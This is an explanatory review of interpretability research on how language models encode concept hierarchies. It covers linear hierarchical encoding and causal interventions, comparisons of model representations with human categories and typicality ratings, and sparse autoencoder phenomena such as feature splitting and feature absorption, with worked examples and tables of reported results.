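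So word statistics could also account for the parts of Gemma's geometry that nonsense categories don't reproduce. But the calculation starts from WordNet distances and a fitted curve, and it doesn't show that Gemma's training worked this way.

### Broad distinctions first

An earlier theory reaches a similar conclusion from the properties of things instead of from which words appear near each other. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns to predict an item's properties. The network has only two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so the equations for how it learns can be solved exactly.

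A slightly altered version of their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Two animals or two plants therefore share two of their three properties, while an animal and a plant share only one. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits the table of items and properties into independent patterns and gives each a strength s. Up to a common factor, the strength is √3, or about 1.73, for animals against plants, and 1 for both canary against salmon and oak against rose.

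Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small value from which the pattern starts. If ε is tiny, the network learns to separate animals from plants in about 60% of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon. In between, it makes a characteristic mistake. It has learned that the salmon is an animal but not what kind, so for a while its prediction that salmon can fly gets stronger. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time and never goes through this stage.

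In a real language model, WordNet categories appear early. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests 35 of them in the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training. Simple classifiers could detect all 35 categories by step 1,000 of 143,000, and their median accuracy rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 at the end. Categories that come from simple regularities in text should appear early, as these did, but the result doesn't show whether the broad ones came first.

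### Reading the parent from the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues look for hierarchies in the layers where a language model does most of its processing, which none of the work above concerns. They study two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The links in these hierarchies are broader than "is a kind of" and include, for example, Osaka being part of Japan.

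Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, takes the activation s for a child in one layer and approximates the activation for its parent in a later layer as

parent ≈ Ws + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the map W goes from layer 12 to layer 21. The researchers find W by measuring how small changes in s affect the later activation, averaged over eight examples. They fit a separate map for each domain and each level. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the children's activations.

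Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To test whether the maps generalise, the researchers fit them on some branches of a hierarchy and test them on others. For locations, they fit on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa. Only the map has to generalise, because the direction for Japan still uses the model's own activation for "Japan".

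To compute the causal score, the researchers subtract the correct parent's direction from the child's activation, add a different parent's direction, and check whether the model now gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. After this intervention, the model classified Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it still classified LeBron James as a basketball player.

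| Domain | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Causal score, Llama 3.1 8B | Same, plain sentences | Causal score, Qwen3 14B | Same, plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

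The columns for plain sentences use prompts of the form "X is a Y" or "X is part of Y", and the others use multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice items that all four models could classify, causal scores for research topics were only 0.12 to 0.19, although accuracy was 0.53 to 0.69. Plain sentences raised the causal scores considerably, so the low scores are partly due to the prompt. Even with plain sentences, research topics had the lowest causal score in every model.

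Sakata and colleagues computed all these scores only on items that the model had already classified correctly in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed about 10% of the items at the lowest level of the location hierarchy and 56% of those at the lowest level of the research topics. The accuracy of 0.52 for research topics therefore means that the linear map recovers about half of the links that the model can already state in words, not that the model knows half of the taxonomy.

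For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear maps correctly place the dolphin among the cetaceans but then place it under fish instead of mammals. The levels can disagree because the researchers fit the maps for each level separately. Since the filter removed links that the model got wrong, the error probably comes from the map and not from the model's answer. Someone who relied on the map would conclude that the model classifies dolphins as fish.

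The maps work best when restricted to about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in these models' activations. These dimensions differ between domains, but Sakata and colleagues find that the overall arrangement of the directions is similar. They measure how much two sets of points differ in shape, and pairs of hierarchies average 1.88, compared with 4.87 for a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text. Part of this gap may be due to the fitted maps, which were applied to the points for the hierarchies but not to the nouns.

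### Finding the hierarchy is not proof that the model uses it

The same experiments show that a direction can identify the right parent without influencing the model's answer. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and tested it on another, decoding accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the causal score fell sharply. For some pairs of domains, the interventions almost never worked.

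Decoding can also succeed because a classifier has learned facts about particular words rather than the relation between them. This apparently happened in an early test on the language model BERT, described in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The classifier had to tell whether one word was a more general term for another. It was right more than 90% of the time if its training had included the more specific word, but less than 60% of the time, close to chance, if both words were new to it. This is why it matters that Sakata and colleagues test on separate branches.

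Claims of "causal" evidence also need checking. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained classifiers to recognise relations between words, then switched the relevant latents of a sparse autoencoder on and off. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could easily strengthen the signal that one word is a more general term for another, but they could hardly remove it. They measured the effect on the classifier's decision and make no claim about the model's own output.

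Sakata and colleagues do measure the model's output, which makes their evidence stronger. But a successful intervention shows only that a direction can change the answer, and other directions may work equally well. In Qwen3 14B, using the average activation of a parent concept's children changed the answers for locations and organisms slightly more often than the fitted direction did. The model may therefore respond to, for example, a general resemblance to other Japanese cities, without relying on the particular direction the method finds.

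Another way to test whether a model uses the hierarchy is to see whether it draws inferences from a category. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The word is invented, so the models couldn't have memorised the answer. Half the questions paired concepts with no such link, including similar concepts such as bird and bee. The models' answers matched the taxonomy on 79% to 90% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

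The models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar. The correlation with a similarity measure based on human judgements was between 0.59 and 0.68. People are similarly more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins. Rodriguez and colleagues located the parts of the activations responsible for the answers and found that category membership and similarity were entangled there. The models use something like a taxonomy, but its boundaries are less sharp than WordNet's.

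### A statistical origin does not rule out use

Nava and Wyart write that the organisation of word vectors ["may be useful for function, but is not driven by it"](#). This is compatible with the result of Sakata and colleagues, which concerns what the structure does rather than where it comes from. If co-occurrence produces a direction that separates birds from fish, the model can learn to use it later in training because it helps predict the next token.

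In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) observed both in a single experiment. They invented eight entities with names such as "ruper", arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, and gave each group in the tree made-up properties. They described these properties in sentences that never mentioned the tree, and mixed those sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The added sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

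The models learned the groups anyway. When one entity had an additional property, the models gave that property a higher probability for the entity's closest relative than properties of more distant entities. Without the shared properties, this difference disappeared. After the training, a clustering method could also reconstruct the whole tree from the activations of OLMo 2 1B, which it couldn't do before.

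The sentences about each level's properties mentioned all the entities in random order, so closely related entities were no nearer to each other in the text than other pairs. The models must have learned the tree from shared properties, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, and not from names appearing together. The hierarchy they learned from these statistics affected their predictions about facts they had never seen.

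### Where text says little about a category

If hierarchies come from regularities in text, a model should lack those human categories that leave few traces there. Saxe and colleagues calculate how many traces their simple network needs. Suppose that a category has Kₒ members that tend to share K_f properties, in a world of Nₒ items and N_f properties. Members have each of these properties with probability p, and the background probability is q. The category's coherence is

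C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, it can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 properties (C is about 1.3), but not one of 30 items that share 30 properties (C is about 0.7). A language model has no such exact threshold, but the same reasoning suggests that one trained mostly on English has little basis for grouping bats with birds, as the Itza' Maya do.

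In the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, larger models given the same amount of text generalised less along the invented tree. They memorised the individual facts faster, which may have made forming groups less useful. The models also lost the grouping once sentences about it stopped appearing in the training text, so a category that appears only briefly in training may not last.

A lack of text can also hide knowledge that a model has. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of linear map to factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The causal score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, the score was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average.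 In the smaller OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000 times.

Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained examples, but the causal score was 44%. Rarity may also explain the weak scores for research topics, although Sakata and colleagues did not count how often those terms occur. In a specialised field, then, failing to find a direction for a category is poor evidence that the model doesn't know the category.

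## Do models and their feature dictionaries sort things as people do?

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with typicality ratings from classic psychology experiments. The models' vectors fell into roughly the human categories but barely reflected how typical people consider each item to be of its category. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with feature dictionaries, which did no better. Several other studies find much closer agreement with people, largely because they extract concepts from the models differently.

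### Scoring groups and rankings

The 1,049 items come from experiments that Rosch, and later McCloskey and Glucksberg, published between 1973 and 1978. Shani and colleagues needed each model's internal vectors, so they left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. For each item, they took the model's input vector for the word, which is the same in every context, and the word's activation at each layer in a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then grouped the items with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby vectors together. They gave it the number of human categories but no labels.

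To compare the groups with the human categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Suppose there are ten birds and ten pieces of furniture, and a model's two groups are right except that one bird and one chair have swapped places. If one doesn't know an item's group, its category is a coin toss, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the group reduces this to 0.47 bits, so group and category share 0.53 bits of information. Random groups of ten would share 0.04 bits on average. AMI subtracts this luck from both the actual score and the best possible score:

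AMI = (0.53 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.51

AMI is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. With two birds and two pieces of furniture in the wrong group, it falls to 0.25. Groups that look mostly right can therefore have an AMI of about 0.5, although the exact score depends on the number and size of the categories.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine between the item's vector and the vector for the category's name, on the idea that "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They compared this ranking with people's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. For example, if people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, chicken and penguin, and a model ranks them as sparrow, penguin, robin, hawk and chicken, the correlation is only 0.2.

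### Human groups, but little typicality

All the models grouped the items better than chance, with an average AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size made no clear difference in English. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from the text before it. Encoders also did better in a small comparison of model families with similar training data. When Shani and colleagues machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models scored higher, perhaps because the small ones were trained on too little text in those languages.

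It is less clear how much of this grouping is already in the input vectors. Shani and colleagues report a mean AMI of about 0.45 for these vectors in their text, but most of the scores in their detailed table are below 0.15. Bolik and colleagues tested eight models and got scores closer to the table's, with 0.06 to 0.12 for the input vectors and 0.30 to 0.49 at the models' best layers. If the lower figures for the input vectors are right, most of the grouping forms in the model's layers, and Shani and colleagues are wrong to conclude that context only strengthens existing structure.

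Typicality correlations were mostly below 0.2. These are the results for the largest of the three datasets, Rosch's from 1975, which has 552 items:

| Model | Input vectors | Layer with the best groups |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | (has no layers) |
| CLIP text encoder, 63 million parameters | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large, 340 million | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.02 |

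Word2vec, an older method based on word co-occurrence, did better than any of the large decoders. In most models, typicality was also stronger in the input vectors than at the layer with the best groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models keep the boundaries of human categories but lose the structure inside them.

### Are human categories inefficient?

A category saves effort by treating different things alike, at the price of losing detail. Shani and colleagues add up the two costs:

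L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits you learn about an item's identity by knowing its group. For eight items, it is 3 bits if every item has its own group, 1 bit for two groups of four, and 0 for a single group. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item's vector to the center of its group. The weight β sets the balance between the two, and a lower L is better.

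The groups that k-means made from the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories, regardless of the number of groups. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that language models compress aggressively, while human categories serve other purposes, such as flexible generalization and reasoning about causes. They add that this efficiency doesn't make a model more capable. Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

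However, the comparison is biased toward the models. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their distortion can only be calculated in a model's vectors. K-means looks for groups with low distortion in those same vectors, so almost any other grouping would look inefficient by comparison. The result is therefore little evidence about whether human categories are efficient for people.

Shani and colleagues adapt a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a good compression keeps information about a relevant outside variable. They had no such variable and used distortion instead. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, arguing that human semantic categories are efficient and that similar categories can emerge in language models through the same principle, although some leading models end up with simpler systems.

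### Is closeness to the word "bird" a fair test?

The typicality result depends on the assumption that the vectors for typical birds should be close to the vector for the word "bird". TechTalks' *Why LLMs don't think like you* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which acknowledges that closeness to a category's label may depend on different factors than human typicality does.

There are good reasons to doubt that typicality appears as similarity between a member and its category name. On Rosch's account, a typical bird shares many attributes with other birds, so typicality depends on how members relate to each other, not to the name. The activation for "furniture" may also partly reflect an odd sentence, since "This is a furniture" isn't correct English. And in the geometry that Park and colleagues propose for word vectors, all bird words reach equally far along the bird direction,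 so typicality would have to show up elsewhere.

The paper also describes its measure inconsistently, as closeness to the category's name in the text but as closeness to the center of a group in the table captions. The significance levels in the tables imply that Shani and colleagues pooled items from all categories in a dataset. If furniture words are generally closer to "furniture" than bird words are to "bird", pooling adds differences that have nothing to do with typicality. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Bolik and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each category and still found values scattered around zero.

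Other ways of reading the same kind of activations do recover human judgments of degree. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft to hard. For each scale, they averaged the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites to get a direction running from one end of the scale to the other. A word's position along this direction correlated with its human rating, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on the scale. Subtracting opposites removes whatever the two words have in common, whereas a cosine with "bird" includes everything about that word.

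These directions also affect what the model writes. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation along one direction, the model's ratings of the word changed on other scales too. The change was larger for scales whose directions were more closely aligned with the first. For example, pushing "piano" toward beautiful makes the model more likely to call it soft.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived concept vectors from descriptions instead of words, which avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat". They gave Llama 3 70B a series of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and used the activation from which the model predicts "moon" as the vector for the concept. They then used these vectors to predict human ratings on 52 scales within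 categories, such as how fast different animals are. The median correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5.

Neither study tested typicality. But like typicality, speed among animals is a matter of degree, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models extend properties more readily between similar things. The low typicality correlations are better evidence that one simple measure fails than that the models lack graded knowledge of categories.

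### When people pick the odd one out

Psychologists also measure similarity by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. A large collection of these choices covers the 1,854 objects in the THINGS database. Guessing would match a person's choice 33% of the time, and because people disagree, even an ideal predictor would match only about 68%. Xu and colleagues' vectors matched 52%, a little over halfway from guessing to that ceiling, while an older set of word vectors matched 43%. The model did worst when people had chosen by color or texture, which is unsurprising because people saw pictures and the model had only text.

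The same vectors did much better on categories. Xu and colleagues assigned each object to the THINGS category whose prototype its vector resembled most, and were right 91% of the time. That 91% isn't comparable with an AMI of 0.55, because their method starts from the human categories, while k-means finds groups without them.

Researchers can also question models in words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that compared 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They derived 66 dimensions from each set of choices, some of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The models' dimensions aligned strongly with people's. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), GPT-4, two of its successors and DeepSeek-V3 gave words ratings that were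 closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. Newer models did better here, unlike in the comparison by Shani and colleagues. But an answer in words can draw on everything the model computes, while a cosine uses a single vector at a single layer.

No method based on distances could match human similarity judgments perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that these judgments break the rules that any distance must satisfy, such as the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A.

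The most useful comparison for studying hierarchy separates broad distinctions from fine ones. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction and compared them with those of image models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

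| Images in each set of three | Agreement between people | Image models | After training on human-like judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| from broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| from within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| across a category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The image models could identify the boundaries between categories, but the weakest did barely better than chance on broad relations between them. One model placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. People also agreed with one another much less about broad relations than about boundaries, just as human taxonomies differ most at their higher levels.

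To bring the models closer to people, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the human choices for THINGS. This raised the model's agreement with those choices to 62%, close to the ceiling. A linear map can only stretch, rotate or shift vectors, so the model must already have contained most of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. They then used the adjusted model to produce similarity judgments for ImageNet pictures and trained other models on those judgments. On broad relations, the retrained models matched the majority's choice more often than an individual person did. An approximation of the average person will often agree with the majority more than any one person does, so this result doesn't make the models better than people at the task.

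### Comparing sets of active latents

If a feature dictionary splits an activation into meaningful parts, comparing words by those parts might match human judgment better than taking the cosine between whole activations. Bolik and colleagues tested this on the items that Shani and colleagues had collected. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If "robin" and "sparrow" each activate 60 latents and share 40, their similarity is 40/80, or 0.5. In an earlier check on 30,000 snippets of ordinary text, a related measure had produced sensible groups, such as passages about political conferences.

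The sets of latents matched the human categories about as well as the raw activations did, or worse. The table gives the AMI at the best layer, with the range across the dictionaries available for each model.

| Model | Raw activations | Sets of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
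| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In the three largest Gemma models, the best of six dictionaries scored slightly higher than the raw activations, though picking the best of six favors the dictionaries. Correlations with human typicality rankings were again close to zero in most categories. The similarities between sets of latents followed the model's own similarities much more closely than they followed human judgment.

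The typicality test has the same weakness as before, because it compares each item with the name of its category. It also ignores how strongly each latent fires. A bird latent that fires strongly on "robin" and faintly on "penguin" counts the same for both, although one would expect typicality to show up in that difference. The test also gives every active latent equal weight, so one that responds to nouns at the end of a sentence counts as much as one for birds. The experiment shows that the list of active latents is a poor guide to human similarity judgments, but it doesn't show whether the strengths of well-chosen latents would be a better one.

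### What "yellow" does to "shovel"

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stood for properties, "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" should keep the latents it has in "This is a shovel" and gain some for yellow. Bolik and colleagues call this a bag-of-features view, because adding one feature doesn't remove the others.

Results on artificial data support this view. Bolik and colleagues built activations from known directions, trained sparse autoencoders on them, and compared the latents for a pair of concepts to the latents for each concept alone. When the dictionary was large enough, the set of latents for the pair was mostly the union of the two separate sets.

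For the test on real models, they wrote 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, for example for color, size or condition. They looked only at the latents active on the noun itself and calculated

share lost = (latents active on the bare noun but not on the noun with adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

If "shovel" activates 80 latents and 32 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the noun has lost 40% of its latents. Across models and layers, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. It tended to be greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents. Using five adjectives raised the share by roughly another 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually had the largest effect.

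Dictionaries that fix the number of active latents could never pass this test, because they have to drop an old latent whenever a new one activates. But the losses were similar in dictionaries without this limit.

### Why the latents switch off

The shovel latents may be missing because the model already used them at an earlier layer. To check this, Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's dictionary to the activations of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents missing from the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for the first and last layers, so earlier use explains only some of the missing latents. A dictionary trained on one layer may also give inaccurate results when applied to another.

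They also looked at the value that the encoder computes for each lost latent before setting low values to zero. A strongly negative value would suggest that something in the activation opposes the latent, while a value near zero would suggest that the latent's direction is no longer present. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun. In Mistral 7B, almost all were clearly negative. However, a value near zero doesn't show how far a latent fell, because one that dropped from a high value counts the same as one that was barely active to begin with.

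Interference between latents could also switch some of them off, for example if adding "yellow" happens to lower the activation of a latent for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts of these directions caused losses similar in size to the real ones, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, both positive and negative amounts caused heavy losses, even though the real losses were about the same in all the models. Interference may contribute to the real losses, but the simulation didn't reproduce how they varied across layers and models.

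Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one, is a plausible cause of the lost latents. Bolik and colleagues argue that it isn't the main cause, because the Gemma dictionaries are Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, yet they lose about as many latents as the other models' dictionaries. But no model in the comparison has both types of dictionary, so the effect of the design can't be separated from the effect of the model. Matryoshka SAEs may also still have some absorption.

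A better reason to doubt that absorption is the full explanation is that it requires a specific latent that can take over, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents is unlikely to have a latent for yellow shovels, let alone for most of the 200 nouns with their adjectives. Absorption would also have to keep a large share of a noun's latents from activating at once, not just one general latent such as the one for tools.

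Some of the lost latents may respond to grammar rather than to shovels. A latent for a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them, which would help explain why the first adjective matters most. Another test gives weak evidence for this. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict which passages activate the latent. Its predictions were slightly less accurate for lost latents than for those that stayed on. Putting a word with little meaning before the noun would show how much of the loss is due to grammar.

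Context also changes the activation as a whole. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations for about 1,000 words shifted when the surrounding sentence changed, for instance from a neutral sentence to one about the word's sensory properties. The direction and size of the shift differed from word to word, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. The relations between words changed much less and were similar across models. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between concepts in Llama 3 70B hardly changed once the prompt contained 24 examples, whichever examples they used.

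A latent has a fixed direction and threshold, so it can switch off when an activation changes, even if "shovel" stays closer to "spade" than to "violin". So the relations between concepts in the same context are probably more stable than the list of latents active on any one concept.

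## Why does a general feature go silent when a specific one fires?

An "animal" latent can stay off when a text is about an elephant, even though the model represents the elephant as an animal. This effect, called feature absorption, results from how researchers train sparse autoencoders. A dictionary with latents for both "animal" and "elephant" gets a better training score if the elephant latent also carries the information that an elephant is an animal, because the animal latent can then stay off for elephants. Absorption tends to get worse as dictionaries grow, while small dictionaries blend related concepts together. The general concepts a researcher finds therefore depend partly on dictionary size.

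### One latent becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had a single latent for base64, a way of encoding computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same strings. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that decode into readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for. The researchers call this feature splitting.

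The base64 latents look like a small taxonomy, with one parent and three children, but Bricken and colleagues found that the overall pattern was more complex than a tree. Latents from a smaller dictionary could both split and merge in a larger one. They also found splits that would not appear in a human taxonomy. The smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had separate latents for "the" in texts on machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation.

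Splitting does little harm if we can say what each new latent covers. If one latent fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lowercase l, together they still cover every word that starts with L. In absorption, the general latent remains and seems to keep its meaning, but it has exceptions that nobody could guess from its label.

### Why it is cheaper to skip elephants

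Let a be a direction for "animal" and e a direction for whatever distinguishes elephants from other animals. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for an elephant is then a + e, and the activation for an animal with no latent of its own is just a. A dictionary can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the animal latent | a | a |
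| Direction of the elephant latent | e | (a + e)/√2 |
| Animal and elephant coefficients for an elephant | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Animal and elephant coefficients for another animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Total activity for an elephant | 2 | 1.41 |
| Latents active for an elephant | 2 | 1 |

The factor √2 (about 1.41) is the length of a + e, and dividing by it gives a direction of length 1. The reconstruction error is zero in both columns, but training also penalises total activity, so the second solution scores better. If 50 of 1,000 animal tokens are about elephants, the total falls slightly, from 1,050 to about 1,021.

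The encoder can easily produce the pattern in the right-hand column. If the animal latent has the weights a − e, its coefficient for an elephant is (a − e) · (a + e) = 1 − 1 = 0, and its coefficient for other animals is still 1. Training can reach this pattern in small steps because each step lowers the penalty. For example, when the elephant latent has absorbed half of the animal direction, the total for an elephant is 0.5 + 1.12 = 1.62.

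Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a proof of this kind in *A is for Absorption*. In their version the total falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged direction keep its full length of 1.41 and penalise only the coefficient. They also trained small dictionaries on artificial activations made from four known concepts. The dictionary recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one concept occurred only with another. Absorption also appeared in a dictionary that limits the number of active latents instead of using a penalty, since merging two latents frees a place for another.

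In the geometry that Park and colleagues propose, e is the step from "animal" to "elephant", and a + e is the vector for "elephant". An elephant latent that has absorbed "animal" therefore points in the direction their theory predicts for "elephant".

### When the child occurs without the parent

The derivation assumes that "elephant" never occurs without "animal". Every elephant is an animal, but a model might represent "the elephant in the room" without the animal direction. The activation would then be e alone, and the merged latent would wrongly add some of a. The animal latent can't cancel this, because coefficients are never negative. The closest the merged latent can get to e is ½(a + e), which leaves a squared error of ½, whereas separate latents would leave no error.

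Training balances this error against the saving. Chanin and colleagues tested a case in which the child occurred alone 5% of the time. When both concepts were present, the parent latent did not go silent but weakened to 0.67, compared with 1.00 when the parent was present alone.

Varying the parent concept's strength has a similar effect. In another test, the child again occurred only with the parent. The parent latent had a value of 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, but it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Small differences in the activation can therefore determine whether a general latent fires on a given example.

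### Words that start with S

Finding absorption in a real model requires a concept whose members nobody disputes, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled activations. If the probe classifies a word as starting with S, the information is in the activation, and a latent for "starts with S" should fire.

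They searched for such latents in dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. One dictionary had a latent that fired on most words starting with S and on little else. It did not fire on "short", although the probe and the model both identified the word's first letter correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent beforehand, zeroing the latent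 had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "starts with S" component that the latent had absorbed.

To calculate an absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer the model moves the information about the letter to a later token.

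Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including ones for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more latents, as expected from the derivation. "Short" can take over from "starts with S" only if it has its own latent, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these single-word latents. The rate was also higher in dictionaries with fewer latents active at once, where merging is more valuable.

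Allowing more active latents only replaces one error with another. In the sparsest dictionaries, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while in the least sparse they fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. The best level of sparsity differed from letter to letter.

### Recent measurements

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the first-letter test in a standard set of tests for dictionaries. Its version works at every layer and covers partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. A dictionary scores 30% if other latents have taken over three out of ten cases of a concept, according to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026).

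*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports absorption scores for dictionaries of about 64,000 latents trained on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. With randomly selected training data, the score rose from 2.6% after 5 million tokens to 5.6% after 50 million. A dictionary trained on 500 million tokens scored 12%. The dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about equally well. The rise in absorption fits the derivation, since absorption improves the training score and longer training gives it more time to develop.

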